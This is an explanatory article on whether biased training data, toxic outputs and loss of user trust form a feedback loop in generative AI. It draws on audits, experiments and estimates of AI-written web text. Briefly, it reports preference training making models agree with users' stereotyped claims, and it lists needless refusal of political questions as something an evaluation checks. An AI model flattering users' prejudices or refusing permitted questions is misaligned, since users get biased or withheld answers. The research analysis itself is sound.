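# Feedback loops between biased training data, toxic outputs and user trust in generative AI

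## What is the proposed feedback loop?

Generative AI systems learn to produce text, images, audio or video from very large collections of existing material. That material contains human prejudices, and the systems reproduce some of them. People then publish the output, and some of it ends up in the training data for later systems. Several researchers argue that this creates a feedback loop in which bias grows from one round of models to the next. Some describe a second path, in which users who see biased or insulting output lose trust and stop using the system, so its developer no longer gets the ratings and corrections it could have used to fix the system.

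### Training data, bias and trust

Developers train generative models in stages, of which pretraining is the first and largest. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing, most of it from the web. Image generators learn from pictures and their captions. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it on written examples of good answers, then have people compare several answers to the same question and adjust the model towards the kind these raters prefer. Some companies also use ordinary users' conversations and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in general-purpose models increasingly come from post-training.

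Model-written material can enter at either stage. In its public summary of GPT-5.5's training content, OpenAI lists synthetic data (model-produced data) alongside public web content, material from partners and human-written text. The mixture contains more than 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A generation is one round of the cycle, in which a developer trains a model, the model produces outputs, and a successor is trained on data that includes them.

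Bias here means a systematic difference in how a model treats or portrays social groups or viewpoints. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue that bias only has meaning relative to a chosen goal or reference. For example, an image generator that draws nine in ten engineers as men departs from an even split, but it may match the workforce of a particular country. When a model's outputs show more of a bias than its training data did, researchers call this bias amplification.

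Toxic output is text or images that insult, demean or threaten people, and researchers usually score it with an automatic classifier. Toxicity is different from bias, since a polite answer can be biased and a model that insulted every group equally would be toxic but not biased. The difference matters for the loop because a user can recognise an insult immediately, but most bias shows up only when someone compares many answers.

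Trust means a user's willingness to rely on a system. It differs from what people say about AI in surveys, and from how much they use AI, since people also use tools they distrust.

### The four links

In the proposed loop, training data affects outputs, outputs affect both later training data and user trust, and trust affects later training data. Salary advice is a convenient example for tracing these four links because a recent audit measured its bias in some detail.

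Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 86,000 queries about job negotiations to leading language models, varying the signs of gender while keeping qualifications and job the same. When the candidate stated a gender outright, the salary in the advice was $2,408 higher for men on average. When only a first name and pronouns indicated gender, the average gap across four models was $5,820, with a gap of $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B. In the open-ended answers, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men.

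Born and colleagues say their audit cannot locate the source of the bias, which could lie in the pretraining data, post-training, the hidden instructions that companies give their models, or the way a model samples its answers. The training text is the most obvious candidate, with its unequal pay figures and career advice written for breadwinners and caregivers, and it would be the link from data to outputs. They also consider whether the models simply predict what men and women prefer on average, but argue that applying a group average to a person who has revealed no preference is still discrimination, even if the average is right.

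If a careers website publishes the advice, or an applicant posts her recommended target on a forum, a crawler could collect the page and the next model could train on it. The advice could also affect later training data more slowly, by changing behaviour. A woman who asks for less may get less, and her actual salary then enters pay surveys and forum threads. The audit did not test whether anyone follows the advice, so even the first step of this second route is conjecture.

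The link from outputs to trust looks weak in this example. The applicant might well stop relying on the system if she learned that a man with the same record had received a higher figure, but she is unlikely to find out. Born and colleagues point out that an employer usually has the data to compare its offers to men and women, while a candidate never sees the advice that an identical counterpart received.

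If she does find out and leaves, she won't be there to complain or give low ratings. The remaining ratings come from people whom the advice suited, and post-training on those ratings moves the model further toward what suits them. This is how proponents describe the link from trust to later data. A less discussed possibility is that she notices nothing, finds the answer helpful and rates it highly, so her approval also becomes training data. Bias can therefore reach later training data whether users lose trust in the model or keep it.

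### Police patrols and departing users

Concern about such feedback loops predates generative AI. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed software that sends police where past records show the most crime. Officers discover crime only where they patrol, and the records of what they discover determine where the software sends them next.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" models the loop as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, every patrol eventually goes to the second area. With equal rates, the long-run split depends on the starting counts and chance in the early draws, so it may not reflect the fact that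 the areas are alike. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, patrols matching the true crime rates would have sent 56.7% of the force to one of two districts, but the model's share for that district drifted towards 100%.

Including crimes reported by residents, which enter the records regardless of where police are, reduced the error but did not remove it. Filtering the inputs did remove it. If police go to an area 90% of the time, the filter discards 90% of the incidents they discover there. These results come from mathematics and simulation, and the filter assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate.

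Generative AI resembles the policing case mainly in the trust half of the cascade. A group of users who have left sends no ratings, much as police make no arrests in a district they don't patrol. The generative case might be milder because people who abandon a chatbot still write on the web, and their writing can reach pretraining, a little like the residents' reports.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops into five types by the part of the system that a decision changes.

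| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system or applies to it | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that mishears them |
| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The measured record of a person | A repaid loan raises a credit score |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | A hiring system learns only about candidates who got the job |
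| Outcome | The result that the system tries to predict | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

The classification covers systems that make decisions about people, so it fits text generators only roughly. Feeding outputs back into training data most closely resembles the machine-learning-model loop, while losing distrustful users is a sampling loop. In the voice-assistant example, once non-native speakers stop using the product, the developer receives speech only from native speakers, and the product gets even worse for those who left. Pagan and colleagues describe this as a possibility and provide no measurements of users leaving.

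One simulation of a comparable case involved a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of them less interested in the item the platform recommended. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had fallen from 504 users to 89. In another simulation by the same researchers, the loop was beneficial. The platform initially underestimated one group's interest, but each new click supplied better information, and the error shrank to about zero.

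### Reinforcing loops, balancing loops and gain

In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction. In a balancing loop, a change sets off effects that reduce it, as when users complain about toxic answers and a developer retrains the model in response. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, which can be confusing because a "positive" loop may be harmful.

Whether a loop reinforces bias is only half of the question, since a reinforcing loop can be too weak to matter. Its strength is the loop gain, written *g*: the part of a one-unit rise in bias that returns as added bias one generation later. Suppose that some constant source, such as human-written text, contributes an amount of bias *b* to every generation. Then

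bias in the next generation = *b* + *g* × bias in this generation.

The total bias goes from *b* to *b* + *gb*, then to *b* + *gb* + *g*²*b*, and so on. If the gain *g* is between 0 and 1, each addition is smaller than the last and the total settles at *b*/(1 − *g*). A gain of 0.1 adds about 11% to the original bias, a gain of 0.5 doubles it, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1 or more, the bias keeps growing. A balancing loop has a negative gain, and at −0.5 the bias settles at two thirds of its original level.

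As an illustration, if the constant source produced the whole $2,408 salary gap, a gain of 0.5 would widen the gap to $3,612 after one generation, $4,214 after two and $4,515 after three, approaching a ceiling of $4,816. With a gain of 0.1, the gap would level off at about $2,676.

The gain of a path is the product of its links. If a one-unit rise in output bias raises the bias of the next training set by 0.2, and the next model passes on half of that, the path has a gain of 0.1. One very weak link can therefore make a whole path negligible, however strong the others are. The gain of the path through trust, which may be positive or negative, is added to this. The formula simplifies in at least one way by keeping *b* fixed, even though model-written text that replaces human text also removes some of the bias the human text carried. Estimating *g* requires measuring the separate links.

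### Who has proposed the cascade

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave an early account of the part of the loop that involves data. According to a summary by the media company Bertelsmann, the paper argues that generated text can reinforce biases both in the people who read it and in future models that train on it. Later publications also describe this as a possibility. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to risks for industry and public authorities, lists self-reinforcing effects as a particular concern where a bias becomes entrenched in data. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) says that errors and biases "could compound with each successive generation", and gives the example of a legal model that is biased against consumers and whose outputs are used to train its successors. The paper also notes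 that people paid by developers to label training data sometimes use a model to do the work.

In *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect*, Adapala (2025) tested a version of the loop that includes human feedback and concerns quality rather than bias. In this version, worse output leads to worse feedback, which leads to worse training data. The idea extends model collapse, the decline that can follow repeated training on model outputs. As predicted, the accuracy of a small handwritten-digit classifier fell from 0.90 to 0.57 over ten rounds. A language model did not decline when it trained only on its own summaries that had passed a quality filter. Both tests used simulated feedback, so neither test provides much evidence about how real users behave.

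*Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025), an essay comparing the Church's treatment of Galileo with content moderation by technology companies, contains the plainest statement of the trust half of the loop. It warns of a runaway loop in which biased output drives users away, and their departure deprives models of corrective feedback. The essay makes this claim in one sentence and gives no data on departing users to support it. The surrounding figures concern deceptive answers and factual errors in medical summaries. The essay also cites a meta-analysis of 18 trust surveys, but the earlier section it refers to contains no such analysis. One survey result it does report weighs against the loop. Across 30 European countries, 54% of respondents relied on AI-filtered feeds for news or work, while only 28% expressed high trust. If people keep using systems they distrust,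 a loss of trust does not necessarily reduce the feedback models receive.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) makes the boldest claim about how bias grows. In its "vicious loop", biased outputs shape human decisions, the results enter the text and ratings that train the next model, and each model is more biased than the last. The paper supports the step from model to human with an experiment in which people making hiring decisions adopted the racial preferences of a moderately biased system almost exactly. It also cites several studies that found stronger biases in newer models, but it cites no source for the step in which the results return to the training data.

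The rise across models does not fill that gap, because it could have other causes. Marin-Llobet and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to avoid overt prejudice but does not stop covert associations from growing as models get larger. The word "compound" also does not specify how large the effect is. In the simple formula, any gain above 0 makes each generation more biased than the last, even if the total soon levels off.

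The two papers rely on opposite assumptions about users. In Torkestani and Mansouri's account, users see the bias and leave, while in that of Marin-Llobet and colleagues, they stay and adopt it. Both could be right about different outputs. Participants in the hiring experiment pushed back only when the system's bias was extreme and unmistakable, which suggests that users' responses may depend on how severe and obvious the bias is.

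## How much of the bias and toxicity in training data reaches the outputs?

To measure the link between training data and outputs, researchers need to know both what a model learned from and what it produces. Few developers publish their data in enough detail, so most of the evidence comes from small models that researchers trained themselves or from tests of finished models. Those tests, like the salary audit, cannot locate the source of a bias.

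### How models learn and exaggerate associations

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*, write the probability of a whole passage as the product of these predictions:

*p*(passage) = *p*(token 1) × *p*(token 2 | token 1) × *p*(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

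Pretraining adjusts the model to make the passages in its training data as probable as possible. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" in 70% of cases and "he" in the rest, the model does best by giving "she" a probability of 70%. It learns grammar and geography the same way, and the training objective doesn't distinguish them from stereotypes.

A model that predicted perfectly would match the proportions in its data, but software can exaggerate them when it turns the model's probabilities into text. If the data refer to nurses as "she" 70% of the time and "he" 30% of the time, greedy search, which always takes the most likely token, would write "she" every time. Random sampling in proportion to the probabilities would preserve the 70%. Many common settings lie in between. Temperature, for example, controls how random the sampling is. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and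 rescales them, which turns 70% into 84%.

Short prompts can have a similar effect. Say a training set has 100 pictures of engineers, 70 of men and 30 of women, and 25 of the women are captioned "female engineer" while everyone else is captioned "engineer". Men then appear in 70 of the 75 pictures with the plain caption. A generator that learned these captions correctly will draw men about 93% of the time when a user types "engineer", although only 70% of the engineers in its data were men.

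Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that the image generator Stable Diffusion seemed to amplify the links between gender and occupation considerably. But the training captions often mentioned gender, while the researchers' prompts did not. Once they allowed for such differences, most of the apparent amplification disappeared. This suggests that the model itself adds less bias than it first appeared to, but the finding matters less for the proposed loop, because users still type short prompts and publish the skewed images that result.

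Some bias may not come from the training data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite experiments in which language models preferred machine-written text to human text and developed biases toward invented social groups that no training text could have described. In the formula for the loop, such biases add to the constant source *b*, and cleaner data would not remove them.

### Toxic data and later detoxification

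Early research on toxicity focused on pretrained models and the web text they were trained on. For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues collected 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web and had language models complete each one 25 times. They scored the completions with Perspective, an automatic classifier, and recorded the highest toxicity score for each beginning. Models of that period sometimes produced toxic text even from harmless beginnings. As one remedy, the team pretrained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents.

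In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared two public collections of image-caption pairs from the web and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the collection with 2 billion pairs than in the one with 400 million.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether more toxic training data leads to more toxic output. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on a filtered collection of web text called C4. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation, so that the toxic share ran from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They kept the amount of clean text constant so that a loss of good data could not explain any effect. They trained each version twice with different random starting points.

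The researchers then tried several ways to detoxify the models. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt to be respectful. They also fine-tuned the models on written examples and trained them on pairs of better and worse answers using direct preference optimization (DPO). Their main method, steering, acts while the model is writing. They found the directions in the model's internal activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text, then pushed 30 of its 384 attention heads (components that pass information between words) away from toxicity.

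The table gives Perspective scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of benign and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups. Lower scores mean less toxic outputs.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Fine-tuning on written examples | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.86 | 27.45 |
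| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The model trained on toxic data produced more toxic outputs than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic outputs after every treatment. The pattern also held on *RealToxicityPrompts*, where DPO lowered the toxicity score to 29.67 for the clean model and 13.02 for the model trained on toxic data.

Li and colleagues measured how much detoxification raised the models' prediction error on ordinary web text. With weak steering, the two models had nearly equal error, at 2.63 and 2.65, although their toxicity differed greatly. With strong steering, the model trained with toxic data had the higher error, at 3.23 against 2.88.

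Their explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share directions. They define a concept's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity to any other concept. An entanglement of 0 means the concept has a direction to itself. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of about 0.43 (√(8/44)) or more. A feature that was rare in the toy network's training data was more entangled than the others, and it became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

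If toxicity is rare in the training data, a model may represent it in a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. With more toxic examples, the direction may become more distinct. Consistent with this, simple classifiers that read the activity of single attention heads recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on clean data. The difference was greatest among the heads that gave the most accurate classifiers, which are the ones that steering uses.

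The effect of toxic training data on outputs can change sign depending on what the developer does after pretraining. Going from clean data to 10% toxic data raised the ToxiGen toxicity score by 8 points in the untreated model but lowered it by 11 points after DPO. If the effect is negative, more toxicity on the web makes the next model's finished outputs less toxic, and this part of the feedback loop becomes a balancing one. The benefit has a limit, since the score after DPO rose from 26.88 with 15% toxic data to 29.34 with 20%.

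These numbers are not a reliable guide to commercial systems. The models were trained on at most 26 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of the amount in GPT-5.5's training mixture, and their toxic text came from a single, extreme source. The toxic data improved the results of fine-tuning on examples, a standard part of post-training, by less than two points. The experiment also measured only toxicity, and bias in polite text might not form a clear direction that a developer can steer the model away from.

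Post-training does not always reduce toxicity. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on a public set of human preferences and found almost no net change in toxicity. Part of the reason was the preference data, in which 5.7% of the answers that raters preferred were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of those they rejected. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers made the models more toxic, and training on the comparisons between answers then roughly reversed the increase.

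The same training raised the models' rate of agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements from below 40% to above 80%. The researchers suspect that training for helpfulness had made the models more inclined to agree with whatever a user claimed, so the increase is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Still, a user who states a prejudice gets a biased answer if the model agrees, whatever the cause.

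### Overt and covert bias

Developers can only train a model against bias that they or their raters notice. Bias is overt if it appears when a prompt names a group, and covert if it appears only when the prompt hints at the group through cues such as a dialect or a habit.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They showed the models tweets in African American English and in Standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. In one set of tests, the tweets were paired by meaning so that only the dialect differed. The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans that researchers have recorded, including those from 1933. Yet when the prompts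 asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive associations.

The bias also affected the models' decisions. In mock trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of Standard American English speakers. The set-up is artificial, but it isolates the effect of dialect.

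To see what human feedback changes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. That of the covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is only one pair of models, but increasing model size had a similar effect, with larger models showing less overt prejudice and more covert prejudice. The researchers argue that data filters and raters remove overt racism because people recognise it, while common sets of ratings contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

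Automatic classifiers have the same weakness. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier findings that language technology misclassifies African American English as hate speech, so some of what researchers measure as toxicity may be dialect.

Newer studies confirm the covert bias but make its contrast with overt bias less clear. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three more recent models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, most gaps between the ratings were small or moderate. The gaps were usually larger when the models saw both tweets together, and in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, they grew by 52% on average. This matters for tasks that rely on comparison, such as ranking job applicants.

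In the side-by-side ratings, naming the dialect often made the bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier result, but Hofmann and colleagues' overt questions were about African Americans, while the newer prompts named the dialect of a tweet. A model can learn to speak well of a racial group without learning to treat a dialect fairly. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports a similar result in ten models, where describing a person as a dialect speaker increased bias more than showing the person's dialect did. Post-training seems to protect the categories that developers had in mind, which probably did not include German dialects.

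Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, extended the comparison to age, gender, region, religion, social class and caste. They adapted a standard test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), in which many stories leave out the information needed for an answer. In one story an old man and a younger man try to remember a party, and the question is which of them has trouble remembering. The correct answer is "unknown". In the adapted version the two become Person A, who has wrinkles, and Person B, who has smooth skin. For these stories the bias score is

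bias = (share of answers that pick a person) × (2 × stereotyped share of those answers − 1),

so 0 means no stereotyping and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype. Eight open-weight models had an average score of 0.05 when the story named the groups and 0.31 when it gave only cues. They correctly answered "unknown" 87% of the time with named groups and 27% of the time with cues. These averages imply that roughly 71% of the answers that picked a person on the basis of a cue followed the stereotype. Irrelevant details such as a blue pen had little effect, so the content of the cues was responsible. Caste had the highest average score, at 0.60, and gender the lowest. Gender is also the dimension that researchers have studied most, which may be why.

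Covert bias is more troubling for the feedback loop than overt bias because it passes through post-training more easily and people who publish or rate the outputs are less likely to notice it.

### How biased are current models?

The commercial models in *ImplicitBBQ* did much better than the open-weight ones. With indirect cues, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.10, GPT-5 mini 0.09 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.03, although Vedula and colleagues tested them on only 600 questions. GPT-5 mini still picked a person in 58% of the unclear cases, but its guesses followed the stereotype only slightly more often than not. These are the smaller, cheaper models of their families. In the salary audit by Born and colleagues, the gap was wider when only a name and pronouns indicated gender, so the low scores are not enough to conclude that covert bias has nearly gone from commercial systems.

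Developers report some of their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. One Anthropic card has separate sections on political even-handedness, the bias benchmark BBQ and election integrity. The original BBQ questions mostly name the groups outright, so a model can score well on them and still stereotype people from indirect cues, as the open-weight models did.

AI companies pay the most attention to political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets a goal of no political bias in any direction for ChatGPT. The evaluation covers five problems: dismissing a user's view, escalating it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and needlessly refusing political questions. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). According to Windows Central's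 *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the company found signs of political bias in less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use.

That rate covers all answers, including those about recipes and computer code, so it may understate bias on topics where it is more likely. Even a rate this low allows up to 100,000 biased answers in every billion. A company that grades its model with another of its models may miss any slant that the two share.

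Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) judges a model by whether it treats opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. A model that volunteered opinions to both sides equally could do well on this measure and badly on OpenAI's, so the two companies' results are not comparable.

Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which people overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. These perceptions don't prove that the models are slanted, but users respond to them.

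The rate of biased answers also depends heavily on the group. Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2026), in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, asked three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for advice in everyday situations, such as whether to hire a candidate or accept a patient. The answers were biased in 11% of cases for sociodemographic groups, such as old people or Asian Americans, and in 60% of cases for groups that people perceive as threatening, such as those with a criminal record. Some of the answers in the 60% may not reflect prejudice, since a criminal record can be relevant to some decisions, but it is rarely a reason for a doctor to turn someone away. Separate guardrail models, which screen prompts for harmful content, reduced the biased answers by only 1.4% to 10.4%.

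### Have newer releases become less biased?

Few researchers have run the same test on several releases from one developer. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) did so in *When LLMs Imagine People*, asking each model to brainstorm "diverse user profiles" with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. They collected 10,000 profiles per model.

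They then measured how strongly each identity trait went together with each social one, using a statistic called Cramér's V:

*V* = √(χ² / (*n* × min(*k* − 1, *r* − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the observed combinations of traits differ from those expected if the traits were independent, *n* is the number of profiles, and *k* and *r* are the numbers of categories. If ethnicity and occupation were independent, *V* would be 0. The researchers rescaled the results so that anything above 1 counts as very high bias. The table shows the average over all 16 pairs of traits and the results for three of them.

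| OpenAI release | Average | Ethnicity and occupation | Gender and occupation | Gender and social class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.803 | 1.132 | 0.995 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4 | 0.707 | 1.064 | 0.803 | 0.358 |
| GPT-4o | 0.678 | 0.796 | 0.939 | 0.542 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.838 | 1.095 | 0.998 | 0.497 |
| GPT-5 | 0.950 | 1.368 | 1.066 | 0.398 |

Average bias fell for two releases and then rose above its starting point. The trend differed between pairs, and the link between gender and social class was weaker in GPT-5 than in GPT-3.5. The last two releases fit the claim by Marin-Llobet and colleagues that bias grows with each new generation of models, but the results as a whole do not.

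OpenAI's political-bias test shows the opposite trend, with GPT-5 about 30% less biased than GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because a model can become less politically biased while the people it invents become more predictable.

*V* also measures any association between identity and occupation, including one that reverses an old pattern, so a high value does not necessarily mean more familiar stereotyping. An average of 3.7% of lesbian profiles from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families worked in IT and software, compared with 22% from GPT-5, where the figure for gay profiles was 16%. Including such reversals is consistent with defining bias as a systematic difference in portrayal, but GPT-5's *V* of 0.950 does not by itself show that it is the most prejudiced of the five.

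Measured bias could fall steadily on a good test even with a feedback loop, because the constant source *b* can shrink while the loop returns part of each release's bias to the next. Suppose the gain is 0.5, *b* is 10 and bias has settled at 20. Better data selection and post-training then cut *b* by a fifth with each release, to 8, 6.4 and 5.12. Bias falls to 18, 15.4 and 12.82. With the same improvements but no loop, bias would have been 5.12 by the third release.

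A rising trend is also inconclusive, since other changes between releases can raise *b*. To isolate the effect of the loop, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with earlier models' outputs in its data and one without.

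## How do model outputs get into later training data, and how much does?

A biased answer can affect later models only if someone saves or publishes it. Outputs reach training data through web pages, stored conversations, synthetic data and the work of paid annotators. Retrieval, in which a model looks up web pages before it answers, lets the model use earlier outputs without retraining.

| Route | Who controls it | How soon it can act |
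|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Website owners, crawler operators and developers | At the next pretraining, often years later |
| Conversations and ratings | The developer | At the next round of post-training |
| Synthetic data | The developer | At the next training run of any kind |
| Annotators who use AI | The annotators, perhaps without the developer's knowledge | At the next round of post-training |
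| Retrieval | Website owners and search engines | Once a search engine lists the page |

### The routes back

Crawlers are programs that download web pages automatically. The non-profit Common Crawl has archived the public web since 2008 and takes a new snapshot about once a month. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a pretraining collection that comes mostly from these snapshots. Nobody controls the whole route from web page to training data, since website owners decide what to publish and can block crawlers, while developers decide which pages to keep. The route can also be slow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) used a collection of 240 trillion tokens that ends before 2023, so its models were trained on almost no text from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

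Stored conversations contain a model's own answers along with users' replies and votes. If the developer chooses to use them, these answers can influence the next round of post-training without first being published. Users who leave stop supplying this data.

Developers also produce synthetic data on purpose, partly because the supply of good human text is limited. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small language model trained partly on synthetic textbooks. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to compare web text with rephrased text, generated textbooks and mixtures of natural and synthetic text. Models learned no faster from rephrased text alone than from ordinary web text, which gives developers a reason to keep using both.

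Synthetic text is cheap to generate. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters generated post-training data and a larger model judged it. Generating the examples of helpful answers cost $15.56, out of $1,068.23 for the whole dataset. The larger model's preferences also matter, because its judgments help determine which examples the next model learns from.

Some annotators have a model label training data for them. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found machine-written text increasing in crowd work, the paid online piecework that often supplies such labels. When this happens, a developer who paid for human judgement gets a model's instead, possibly with the biases that the human raters were supposed to correct.

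Retrieval is the fastest way for model outputs to reach a model, and it can happen even if the model's training data is perfectly clean. He et al. sent 10,000 how-to queries to Bing between February and August 2025. For 43.8% of the queries, at least one of the top ten results came from a site that consisted mostly of machine-written text. For 63.5%, at least one of the top twenty did. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. He et al. did not test chatbots, but a chatbot that relied on similar results would often retrieve pages from such sites.

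*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that retrieved documents can lend authority to a conclusion they don't support. If so, a biased claim may look more credible after a chatbot repeats it with a citation than it did on the original page. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

### How much of the web is AI text?

The largest survey, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. It left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had generated or edited. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true share was between 22.9% and 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points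 a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

AI text is most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues grouped sites into six tiers by PageRank, which measures how many other sites link to a site and how well linked those sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central ones, which belong to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. The two least central tiers held 70.5% of the pages and accounted for 78.8% of the increase in AI text since December 2021.

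The share also varies by language and type of site. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. A developer who trains mostly on English commercial pages will therefore collect far more AI text than one who trains mostly on university and government pages.

### Correcting for detector error

Software that looks for AI text misses some of it and flags some human writing by mistake. Let *p* be the true share of AI pages, *s* the detector's sensitivity (the share of AI pages that it flags) and *f* its false-positive rate (the share of human pages that it flags). Then

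flagged share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*),

and solving for the true share gives

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For example, if a detector with a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.5% flags 25% of a set of pages, the true share is about 30%.

Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate from 30 snapshots from before 2022, when there was very little AI text on the web. Their main detector, an open version of Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those snapshots and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. To check that these flags were mistakes, they ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which the open version had flagged. They estimated sensitivity using texts of known origin. The open detector caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts but only 36.3% of AI texts in other languages.

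The statistical model estimates the true share separately for each combination of language, page length, centrality and domain type. It then weights each estimate by the number of pages of that kind, so the total represents the whole snapshot and not just the sample.

A second detector, Binoculars, scored the pages that contained English. Its *s* − *f* was close to zero on real web pages, so it could hardly tell AI pages from human ones. The estimate therefore depends mostly on Pangram and has little of the added reliability that two detectors with unrelated errors should give.

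Pangram's sensitivity is also uncertain, ranging from 66% to 100% on English test collections it was not trained on. In the example above, that range would put the true share between 21% and 33%. The published interval is much narrower because the statistical model combines the collections and assumes sensitivity on web pages stays close to the combined value. If the detector misses text from the newest models more often, the true share is higher than 24%.

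### Why other estimates differ

He and colleagues counted whole sites. They took 15 pages from each English-language site, scored each page with the detector Binoculars, and trained a simple classifier to recognise sites where most of the text is machine-written. Combining pages avoided much of the detector's error. In tests, the method mislabelled 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. They did not count sites that a human had written and a model had polished.

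He and colleagues found that 2.0% of the sites that first appeared in their Common Crawl sample in the second half of 2022 were mostly machine-written. The share rose to 25.0% for the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for January to July 2026. The recent fall may be due to their detector, which missed all 67 sites they generated with the website builder Wix in September 2026, as well as the test sites they made with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They treat their figures as lower bounds.

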